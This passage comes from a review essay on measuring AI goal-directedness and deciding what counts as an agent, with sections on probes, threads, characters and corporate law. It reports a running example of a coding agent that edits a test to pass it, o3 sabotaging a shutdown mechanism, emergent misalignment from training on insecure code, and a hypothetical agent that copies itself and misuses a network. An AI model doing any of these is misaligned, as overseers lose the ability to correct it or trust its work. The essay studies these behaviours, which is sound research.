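A guess that gives each option a probability of ½ scores log ½ = −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The score falls steeply when the mouse makes a few mistakes. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores the same as one that always takes it, because both are equally predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this can give the mouse that avoids cheese a negative score.

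Easy goals yield low goal-directedness scores. In a simulated world with a cliff and gusts of wind, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four. The best behaviour scored lower, because more ways of behaving would have reached the target. For the same reason, a coding agent that passes a very easy test suite has given little evidence that it was trying to pass.

They also prove a result that explains why some goals are hard to separate. If the coding agent can affect the developer's approval only through the test report, its score for the report must be at least as high as its score for approval. An agent that wanted only approval would therefore appear to want a good report for its own sake, at least until it had another way to win approval.

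The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly that, much as Dennett's lectern can be described as wanting to stay where it is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. It would be better to measure a coding agent's effect on test results or shipping charges. A low score doesn't show that a system has no goal, since the researcher may have overlooked the right one. Calculating the score also requires trying other behaviour in the same environment, which may take too much computing if the environment is complicated.

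### Able but not willing

If a coding agent fails to find a fault, it may be incapable of finding it or may not have tried very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using all its relevant abilities:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

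In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each any number of times, but every measurement contained an error. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the model's skill at measuring would let it reach 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it fully uses the skill it has.

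Everitt and colleagues estimated each ability separately. For example, they asked the model only for the height of a block, recorded its errors, and simulated how good its towers would be if it measured equally well while building. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without remeasuring.

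The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. The score also differed from ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower to instructions, but no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

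These models are old, and stacking five blocks is a small task. The models may also have skipped measurements because their developers trained them to keep answers short, in which case they might have been pursuing brevity. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt.

The formula can reveal a mistake about the goal. Suppose a coding agent can find and correct 90 out of 100 faults when a developer asks it to. When the developer instead asks it to make failing tests pass, it corrects the code in 60 cases and edits the test in 40. Random edits would repair nothing. The agent scores 60/90, or 0.67, if the goal is a working program, and 100/90, or 1.11, if the goal is passing tests. A score above 1 means that someone has underestimated the agent's abilities, in this case by forgetting that it can edit tests.

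### A language model in a maze

All these measures ignore the system's internal workings. Arghal and colleagues studied both those and behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, mazes written as text, and it chose one step at a time. The text showed all the walls, the goal and the model's position, so a failure could not be due to poor exploration.

The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with six wall densities. Arghal and colleagues made ten mazes for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times in each, for 3,000 runs in all. They stopped a run when the model had taken one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route.

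The model chose an optimal step 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest. All of its steps were optimal in grids without internal walls, but only 67% were in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence that the model was responding to the route rather than to an accidental feature of the layout.

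Next, Arghal and colleagues added a key.

| Maze | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| The key opens a door on the way to the goal | 100% | 100% |
| There is no door, so the key is useless | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | – |

The model handled a necessary subgoal perfectly, but it also tended to move towards a key that did nothing. In the maze without a door, 75% of its wasted steps went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from texts about games that keys lead to progress, and that the instruction in the prompt didn't fully override this. Saying that the model wants to reach the goal still describes it well, but doesn't predict these detours.

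To look inside the model, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts some fact from a model's internal activity. Given the activity just before the model began writing its reasoning, the probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Its map often marked several squares near the goal as the goal, though its best guess was on average less than two squares from the real one, even in the largest grids. A simpler linear probe did much worse, which suggests that the model stores the map in a complicated form.

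The blurred maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the probe's map had been correct. If the maps do explain these mistakes, the model was often pursuing the goal competently with an inaccurate map. But some of the steps must have fit the probe's map by luck, since there are only four directions. Overall, the real maze accounted for the model's steps better than the probe's single best map did. Arghal and colleagues got a closer fit by using several possible positions for the model and the goal from the probe, but that also gives any step more chances to count as right.

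Arghal and colleagues used a second kind of probe to look for the model's plans. The probe correctly predicted the model's next step 66% of the time after reasoning, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% by chance. Longer plans were easier to decode before reasoning, when the probe got the first five steps exactly right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. The accuracy of the decoded maps dropped from about 75% to 60% during reasoning. The researchers think the model's internal activity shifts from the general layout to the step it is about to take.

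A probe can find information that the model never uses. Arghal and colleagues therefore replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the places where the probes had worked, did not change the model's steps. Its choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in all layers at once, either where the model read the maze or just before it answered. The evidence that the decoded maps guide the model is therefore still weak.

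### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples alter the story of the mouse.

If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese may behave just like one that is wandering about. This is the old problem of the cat at the empty mousehole, and the measures only partly solve it. MEG gives both mice a score of 0, because neither can affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available here, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. MacDermott and colleagues could agree, since they treat a score as evidence, and this maze can't provide any. Everitt's formula is undefined here, because it divides zero by zero. Kenton and colleagues have the best reply, which is to put some cheese in the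 maze and see whether the mouse changes course.

Another objection is that a goal can be described at different levels of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now or be willing to wait. An experimenter can separate some of these by offering different food or delaying it, but there will always be further descriptions that nobody has tested. MacDermott and colleagues encountered this difficulty when they enlarged the target in the cliff world. The best behaviour was to head for the nearest target squares, and that behaviour scored higher for the narrower goal of reaching those squares than for the goal the researchers had set.

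The measures work least well when there are two mice. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, a researcher has to work out what each expects the other to expect. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the researcher must also assume that the mice are either cooperating or competing. Kenton and colleagues allow for several agents, but they assume that each responds perfectly to the others. A researcher could instead hold one mouse's habits fixed and treat that mouse as part of the maze, but the other mouse's score would then apply only when its partner has those habits.

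Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goal-directedness can be measured by looking at a system's internal workings. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) bases its measure partly on those workings. Rajcic and Søgaard object that two systems may pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their probes did no better than chance at identifying the task from the weights. This result is a reason for caution about inferring goals from raw weights, but it is less relevant to studies like the one with the mazes, which examine a single model's activity while it works on a task.

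They conclude that a score describes how well a system fits a formal model, rather than a property of the system alone. They would prefer to watch goal-directed behaviour develop in realistic simulations with many agents. However, they accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it makes goal-directedness less subjective than their title suggests. Once a researcher has fixed the options and the value of the cheese, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 no matter who does the calculation. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) describes this kind of relativity with a term from physics, "frame of reference". A passenger on a moving train, for example, is at rest relative to the train but moving relative to the platform. Abel and colleagues name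 four conditions as essential to agency and argue that whether a system meets each of them depends on the observer's frame of reference.

This resembles Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction and has the same gap. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues neither define a frame mathematically nor prove their claim, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

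### What watching cannot reveal

An observer who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this under assumptions that favour the observer: the AI knows exactly what each of its actions does in its familiar environment, always chooses the action it expects to work best, and has the goal it appears to have.

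In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and the patient's blood pressure also affects recovery. The hospital then considers using it for patients whose blood pressure is held at one value by another drug. Here are two models of the world that the AI might have learned, with the chance of a good outcome under each:

| | A, usual patients | B, usual patients | A, patients on the other drug | B, patients on the other drug |
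|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Model 2 | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit all the observations so far, including how outcomes vary with blood pressure among the usual patients. An AI with either model would choose B for these patients. For the new patients, it would choose B if it had learned model 1 and A if it had learned model 2. No amount of further observation of the usual patients would reveal which model it had learned.

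An observer can sometimes rule out a choice, and Bellot and colleagues give a formula for when. This is easier if the new condition was already common in the old surroundings. Watching the AI in several settings also narrows the possibilities. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

The problem is worse if the AI's real goal differs from the one the observer sees. Past behaviour then places no limit on which option the AI will prefer in a new setting, unless the observer assumes something about how the two goals are related. In the shop, passing tests and charging the right amount usually go together, so a developer could assume that an agent pursuing one will mostly achieve the other. That assumption helps less the more often the two diverge, and an agent that can edit the tests can make them pass even when the amount charged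 is wrong.

### Looking for attitudes inside

If behaviour leaves so much open, researchers might do better to look for a system's beliefs and goals directly. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this propositional interpretability, and in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) he challenges researchers to build a "thought logger". It would take a description of an AI system's internal processing, perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of the system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes. A better version would also record the system's reasons and the mechanisms behind each attitude. Nobody has such a logger for humans, whose attitudes psychologists infer mostly from behaviour.

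A log for the coding agent might include "wants the tests to pass" or "believes that the expected charge is wrong". Such entries would answer many questions about the agent's goals and beliefs, provided the logger had labelled its internal states correctly.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that internal evidence alone can justify such labels. Researchers often look for beliefs by training a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones. One such probe, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed when other researchers added "not". Probes of the Othello-playing model gave very different results depending on whether researchers categorised the pieces as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". A probe that seems to detect what a model thinks is true might instead be detecting what most people or most experts believe.

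Their main worry is that different attitudes can look alike from the inside. A lawyer may accept a client's story for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Like belief, this acceptance guides what the lawyer says and has to fit with other things the lawyer accepts. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. Belief should respond to evidence but not to a change in the stakes alone, whereas acceptance can depend on the stakes.

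Suppose a probe finds that the coding agent internally represents "this order should cost 5 euros to ship" as true when it edits the test. The developer could run the agent again with a warning that its edits will go straight to customers. If the agent then stops treating the charge as correct, without learning anything new about prices, it had probably only accepted the figure to get the job done. If it changes its mind only after reading the pricing rule, belief is the better description. The probe could track the state in each run, but the developer needs to compare the runs to tell whether the state is a belief or mere acceptance.

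Friedman and Duede want researchers to combine internal methods with demanding tests of behaviour in many different settings. Researchers could use such tests to check the labels from Chalmers's logger, so the two views are closer than they first appear. Connecting an internal state to what the system does next is harder. If a logger records that the agent wants the tests to pass, changing that state should change the agent's edits in the way one would predict from the record. Arghal and colleagues tried a simpler version of that experiment with the position of a goal in a maze, and so far their results are too weak to support a log of what the model wants.

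## Which thing is the agent, a question sharpened since 2023

Anyone logging what a coding agent wants would also have to specify which thing has those wants. Earlier theorists rarely faced that question. Anscombe's man at the pump has one body, which a witness can point at. When someone plans on Monday to be in Lisbon on Friday, Bratman's account of commitment depends on the same person making the plan and boarding the plane, but nobody asks whether they are the same. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether having the same body or the same memories makes someone the same person over time. In everyday life body and memories stay together, so the disagreement seldom affects how we count the people in a room.

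A language model's weights, the machines that run it and its conversations do not correspond one to one. One set of weights serves many conversations at once, and successive replies in one conversation may come from different machines. A developer can also copy a run halfway through, or delete part of its memory and have it continue from the altered text.

Suppose the online shop's harness starts five copies of the coding agent with the same prompt. Each gets its own copy of the shop's program, and the harness keeps the first version that passes every test. Four start correcting the comparison. The fifth changes the expected shipping charge in the test from 0 to 5 and finishes first, so the harness installs its version. A week later, the developer hears from overcharged customers and asks which agent changed the test.

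### Weights, machines and threads

David Chalmers, who proposed the thought logger, has also asked what people are talking to when they use a chatbot. In the abstract of *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a talk listed by the Simons Foundation, he answers that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that he reaches this answer by ruling out other candidates. He is looking for something that, among other things, actually processes the messages and produces the replies, lasts through the conversation, and has reasonably coherent beliefs and desires.

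The weights don't fit this description. They are an abstract mathematical function, they don't change during a conversation, and they produce very different behaviour in different contexts. All five of the shop's copies used the same weights, so "the model changed the test" is true only in the same sense as "the model corrected the code".

The hardware is no better a candidate for the agent. The first message in a conversation may go to a data centre in New York, the next to Texas and a third to California. A single chip may also work on many conversations at once, so the chip that computed the fifth copy's edit could have been running the other four copies and an unrelated conversation at the same time.

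A better candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines run it. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart. Several computers around the world store and display the cart, but it remains one cart and keeps its contents.

Some services switch models in the middle of a conversation, for example from a fast model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers therefore identifies the agent with a thread, a series of virtual instances in which each continues the previous one's conversation. A thread can survive a change of model as well as a change of hardware.

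This gives the developer a clear answer, which is that there were five threads and one of them changed the test. That is of limited use, because the thread ended when the harness closed the run. The developer's next request will start a new thread with the same weights and probably the same tendency to edit tests. The answer is also less clear if the harness copied a run halfway through a repair instead of starting five runs separately. All five copies would then be successors of the same earlier run, and Chalmers's definition gives no reason to call any one of them the original.

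Chalmers describes these threads as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. This is close to Dennett's test, but Chalmers offers it as the definition of a new word, not as a theory of what belief is. He accepts that a system can easily qualify as having quasi-beliefs. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of a flat.

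The prefix "quasi-" lets the developer say that the fifth copy "quasi-wanted" a passing test suite without first settling whether it has a mind, but it doesn't make the interpretation more reliable. If a different sentence in the prompt would have reversed the quasi-desire, the developer still has to find out which sentences have that effect.

### Whether anything lasts through a conversation

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that users who sense a single companion throughout a conversation are under an illusion. Ten exchanges might take place in ten different data centres, connected only by a transcript. Birch compares this to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time. Even if each doctor gave the next one full transcripts of every appointment, they would still be different people.

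*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that the comparison is unfair because two doctors have different brains and pasts. To match the case of a language model, the second doctor would need exactly the same brain and past experiences as the first. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) make a similar reply but concede that it doesn't cover conversations in which the service changes models.

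Beckmann and Butlin argue that much more than a transcript connects one step to the next. As a model processes each word or fragment, it stores two sets of numbers for it at every layer, a key that works like an index entry and a value that holds the content. When the model processes a later fragment, it compares a query with the stored keys and draws mostly on the values whose keys match best. Llama 3 70B, an open model, has eight such links from each earlier fragment to the current one in each of its 80 layers. By the 101st fragment there are 100 earlier ones, which makes 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers. Links like these carried forward Claude's choice of "rabbit", which it made before writing its line of verse.

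A different model can't use these numbers, so it has to process the transcript and compute its own. If a service changed models just after Claude had written "His hunger", the new model might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a switch replaces one mind with another, so they prefer virtual instances to threads.

Birch could answer that when a conversation moves to another data centre, companies usually don't send the stored numbers. The same model rebuilds them from the transcript, so the transcript may be the only thing that moves. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the rebuilt numbers are almost identical to the old ones, which produced the transcript. Whether a faithful reconstruction counts as the same agent continuing is an old question about personal identity, and facts about data centres won't settle it.

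The dispute about changing models has more practical consequences. If the shop's harness switches models halfway through a repair, the new model will still have the written plan, but it may not share a tendency of the first model that never appeared in the text. A developer who tested only the first model therefore can't assume that the agent is still just as likely to edit a test.

### The characters a model plays

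Perhaps the agent is a character. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed describing a chatbot's beliefs and goals as those of a character it is playing. People can then use everyday psychological words without assuming that the model itself has beliefs and goals.

The model is more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who knows a scripted part in advance. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new word makes some of them less likely. Shanahan and his colleagues call this a superposition of characters, meaning a probability distribution over those still possible.

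On this account, a careful programmer and one who cuts corners could both have followed the instruction to make the failing tests pass. If the model had a 20% probability of producing the corner-cutter, one copy in five would cut corners on average. Asking whether the model is "really" honest would be a mistake, because it produces both characters.

More recent research suggests that some characters last longer than this. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then expressed hostility to humans and gave violent advice in unrelated conversations. A version trained on secure code did not. Examples of bad code can't have taught the model a new opinion on every other subject. Beckmann and Butlin think the training shifted it towards an "evil" character it could already play.

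In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues looked for such characters inside three open models. They had each model answer questions in 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged its internal activity for each role. In Google's Gemma 2, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, although the activity has thousands of dimensions. In all three models, the direction that accounted for the most variation ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which resemble the usual assistant, to roles like ghost and demon. Some users deliberately moved the model away from the assistant end, but some conversations did so through their subject matter alone. Keeping the activity near the assistant end reduced harmful replies.

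Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had gradually come to describe itself as conscious, and altered the stored numbers for its earlier replies without changing the text. They then asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time when the numbers were unaltered, and a "language model" every time when they were altered. The character therefore depended on stored internal states as well as on the words. This was a single conversation with one model, and Beckmann and Butlin call the result preliminary.

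They use this research to propose two further candidates. One is the part of a conversation in which a single character is active, so a conversation that drifts far enough contains two minds in succession. But most people think Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his skull, survived as a changed man. Similarly, a new character in a conversation has access to everything its predecessor "remembered", which makes it harder to call the character a new individual.

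The other candidate is the machinery in the model that produces a given character, wherever that character appears. Suppose a user grows attached to a character called Aura, loses the account, and then gets the same model to produce Aura in a new conversation. We would naturally say that the user has found Aura again, which fits this proposal. One difficulty is that the two conversations share no memories, and Aura might believe something in one and deny it in the other. The proposal also requires characters to be distinct from one another, and so far the evidence for that is only partial.

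In the shop example, if all five copies were playing the usual assistant, the second proposal has the same problem as treating the weights as the agent, because it implies that a single agent both corrected the code and changed the test. If the fifth copy had drifted into another character, someone with access to the model's internal activity might be able to detect the drift. But it may not have drifted, since an assistant whose training rewarded passing tests could change a test while staying in character.

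Keeling and Street locate characters in the conversation itself, where the user and the model each predict and respond to the other. They treat a character as one of Dennett's real patterns, which can survive a change of model. Their comparison with a game of Dungeons & Dragons shows the difficulty. Ascribing wishes to a ruthless queen and a bard helps to predict what happens next in the game, but Keeling and Street deny that these characters have minds, because the minds of the two players explain the game more simply. They reject the parallel explanation for chatbots, in which a model with a mind of its own plays a character without one. Their view may suit a long exchange with a chatbot, but it suits the coding agent poorly, because the developer contributed only one sentence and there was hardly any exchange for a character to emerge from.

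### The model with its harness

A researcher in distributed cognition would probably take the whole arrangement as the unit of analysis. On this view, a single agent tried five repairs and kept one, as a programmer might.

This candidate has an advantage over the others because the harness not only ran the copies but also installed whichever version was finished first. Suppose each copy has a 20% chance of changing the test, and changing the test is always quicker than correcting the code. With one copy, the shop ends up with a false test 20% of the time. With five independent copies, the shop ends up with a false test whenever at least one copy changes the test, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The shop's risk has more than tripled, although nothing about the model or the individual runs has changed.

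| Candidate | Did it change the test? | What the developer could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, and it also corrected the code | Choose another model, or ask the company to retrain this one |
| Hardware | It did the arithmetic, perhaps for all five copies | Nothing useful |
| Thread | Only the fifth did | Discard that run's work |
| Character | It depends on whether the fifth copy had drifted | Watch for drift |
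| Model with harness | Yes, in one of its five attempts | Stop rewarding the fastest pass |

A developer can find out where the tendency to change tests lies by changing one part of the system at a time. If the same model changes tests under several different harnesses, the weights are the best place to look for the cause. If several models change tests under this harness but not under others, the best place to look is the harness. This won't establish which candidate is "really" the agent, but a developer doesn't need to know that to prevent the next edit.

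### When the members disagree

If the harness and its five copies form one agent, that agent has members that may disagree. Philosophers have studied the same problem in companies. In a 1979 paper, Peter French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of who answers to whom and rules for what counts as a corporate decision. According to Fourie, French thought this structure combines the intentions and acts of individuals into a corporate decision. For example, the rules let us redescribe directors raising their hands as the company deciding to build a factory. The shop's harness has a very small structure of this kind, since its rule turns one copy's edit into the system's final answer.

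Christian List and Philip Pettit showed that such a structure can't simply give the group whatever opinions most of its members hold. Suppose the harness asks three copies to vote before any of them edits a file:

- p: the shop's free-shipping rule is still in force.
- q: the failing test states that rule correctly.

If p and q are both true, the code is at fault and the agent should correct it. The copies have read different files, and they vote like this:

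| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Copy 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each copy is consistent, but a majority accepts p, a majority accepts q, and a majority rejects their combination, a pattern called the discursive dilemma. Given these same judgments, the harness leaves the code alone if it follows the majority in the last column, but corrects the code if it takes the majority view on p and on q and draws the conclusion from those.

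The situation need not be rare. If each copy independently has a 70% chance of accepting each claim, the dilemma arises about 13% of the time (6 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3²). Copies of one model are not independent, so they will probably agree more often than independent copies would, including when they are wrong.

List and Pettit proved that any voting method will sometimes leave the group with inconsistent or incomplete opinions if it allows members to hold any consistent opinions, gives every member equal weight, and decides each claim by the same rule. To avoid this, a group must give up one of these conditions. For example, if the harness draws the conclusion from the separate votes on p and q, the group accepts "p and q" although only one copy in three does.

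Asking a group's members therefore can't always reveal what the group accepts, which is a good reason to treat the group's opinions as its own. It doesn't show that the group wants anything. List's definition of an agent requires states that represent how things are and how the agent would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. He is a realist about agency, and believes that firms, courts and states can meet these conditions as literally as a person does. For List, biological, social and electronic "hardware" can all support agency. He compares companies with AI systems because both are nonhuman, goal-directed agents that can do a great deal of good or harm.

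In Fourie's judgement, Manuel Velasquez raised the strongest sustained objection to the idea that corporations are agents. Velasquez argued that actions always originate in a corporation's members, and that the corporation shapes and carries out their intentions but has none of its own. In later work he distinguished the intrinsic intentionality of people, who have conscious minds, from the as-if intentionality that we ascribe to groups by analogy or for legal convenience. Searle drew the same distinction between a person who is thirsty and a lawn that we only describe as thirsty.

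Velasquez's objection works differently for the three copies. In a company, a conscious person casts each vote. The copies' own intentions may be only as-if, so tracing the decision to the group's members may lead to no genuine intention. Tracing it further back, to the engineer who wrote the voting rule, may not help, because that engineer may never have heard of the shop, let alone intended anything about its shipping charges.

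### Counting agents in law

A court that has to decide who owes the customers their money can't wait for philosophers to agree. Fourie's typology is meant to let lawyers ask about AI agents without first deciding whether they are moral agents. It classifies agency by its nature (moral or legal), its mode (individual or collective) and its bearer (human or non-human), which gives eight combinations:

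| Bearer | Moral agency | Legal agency |
|---|---|---|
| An individual human | Conventional | Conventional |
| A human collective, such as a nation | Contested | Contested |
| A non-human collective, such as a company | Contested | Conventional |
| A non-human individual, such as an AI system | Controversial | Controversial |

Legal agency goes beyond legal personhood because a legal agent can create or change rights and duties through its actions. A newborn baby is a legal person and can have rights, but it cannot sign a contract. Companies have legal agency even though philosophers still argue about whether they are moral agents, so Fourie thinks lawmakers could consider giving it to some AI systems. Legal agency for these systems would add to the responsibility of developers and owners without replacing it.

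A court can't use the typology to determine how many agents there are. The shop's five copies could be five non-human individuals, one non-human collective, or a single individual that made five attempts. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) addresses this problem and opens with a story set in 2030, in which someone lets an AI agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the agent that approved the connection.

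Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identification connects an AI system's action to a human who may have to answer for it. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that has the goal. They think the law will need both, because even careful owners can't predict or supervise everything their agents do.

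They explain thick identification with an example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to everything, and a court must punish both to deter either. The shop's copies may be like the twins in the second case. If all five want the suite to pass and none cares which of them gets it to pass, they lose nothing they want when the fifth is shut down after it has finished.

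There is a little evidence on how models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that the computer held "the only copy of you". Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. But a dramatic sentence in a prompt may also lead a model to continue a dramatic story, and the tests, as Arbel and colleagues describe them, don't rule that out.

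Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and go to court. An AI manager would hold the company's master key, a secret code that proves authority to act for it. The manager could also issue limited permissions called tokens. In the shop, each of the five copies might receive a token for editing program files but not tests. Every action would carry a digital signature, and a public register would link the company to its owners. The law would treat anything done with a valid token as the company's own act, so nobody would have to decide whether the five copies were one agent or five.

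This proposal looks workable as thin identification. Banks and websites already rely on digital signatures, and the shop's developer could see at once which token authorised a change. The proposal would also give an agent its own money to compensate customers, which the shop's agent lacked. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, although courts could hold them liable for more if they had left the company with too little money or ordered the wrongdoing themselves. Arbel and colleagues expect that governments will eventually have to make registration compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public. People who don't choose to deal with an agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, have no chance to insist that it be registered.

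They base thick identification on a prediction about incentives. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so a manager that holds the key should share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly will lose money and close. Those that survive should behave like single agents and take care to avoid fines.

That might happen with managers that plan far ahead. A fine is less likely to help with an agent that changes tests out of a habit acquired in training, because the prospect of a fine may not affect the habit. The fine would reduce the company's balance but leave the model's weights unchanged, and every other A-corp that used the same model would have an agent with the same habit.
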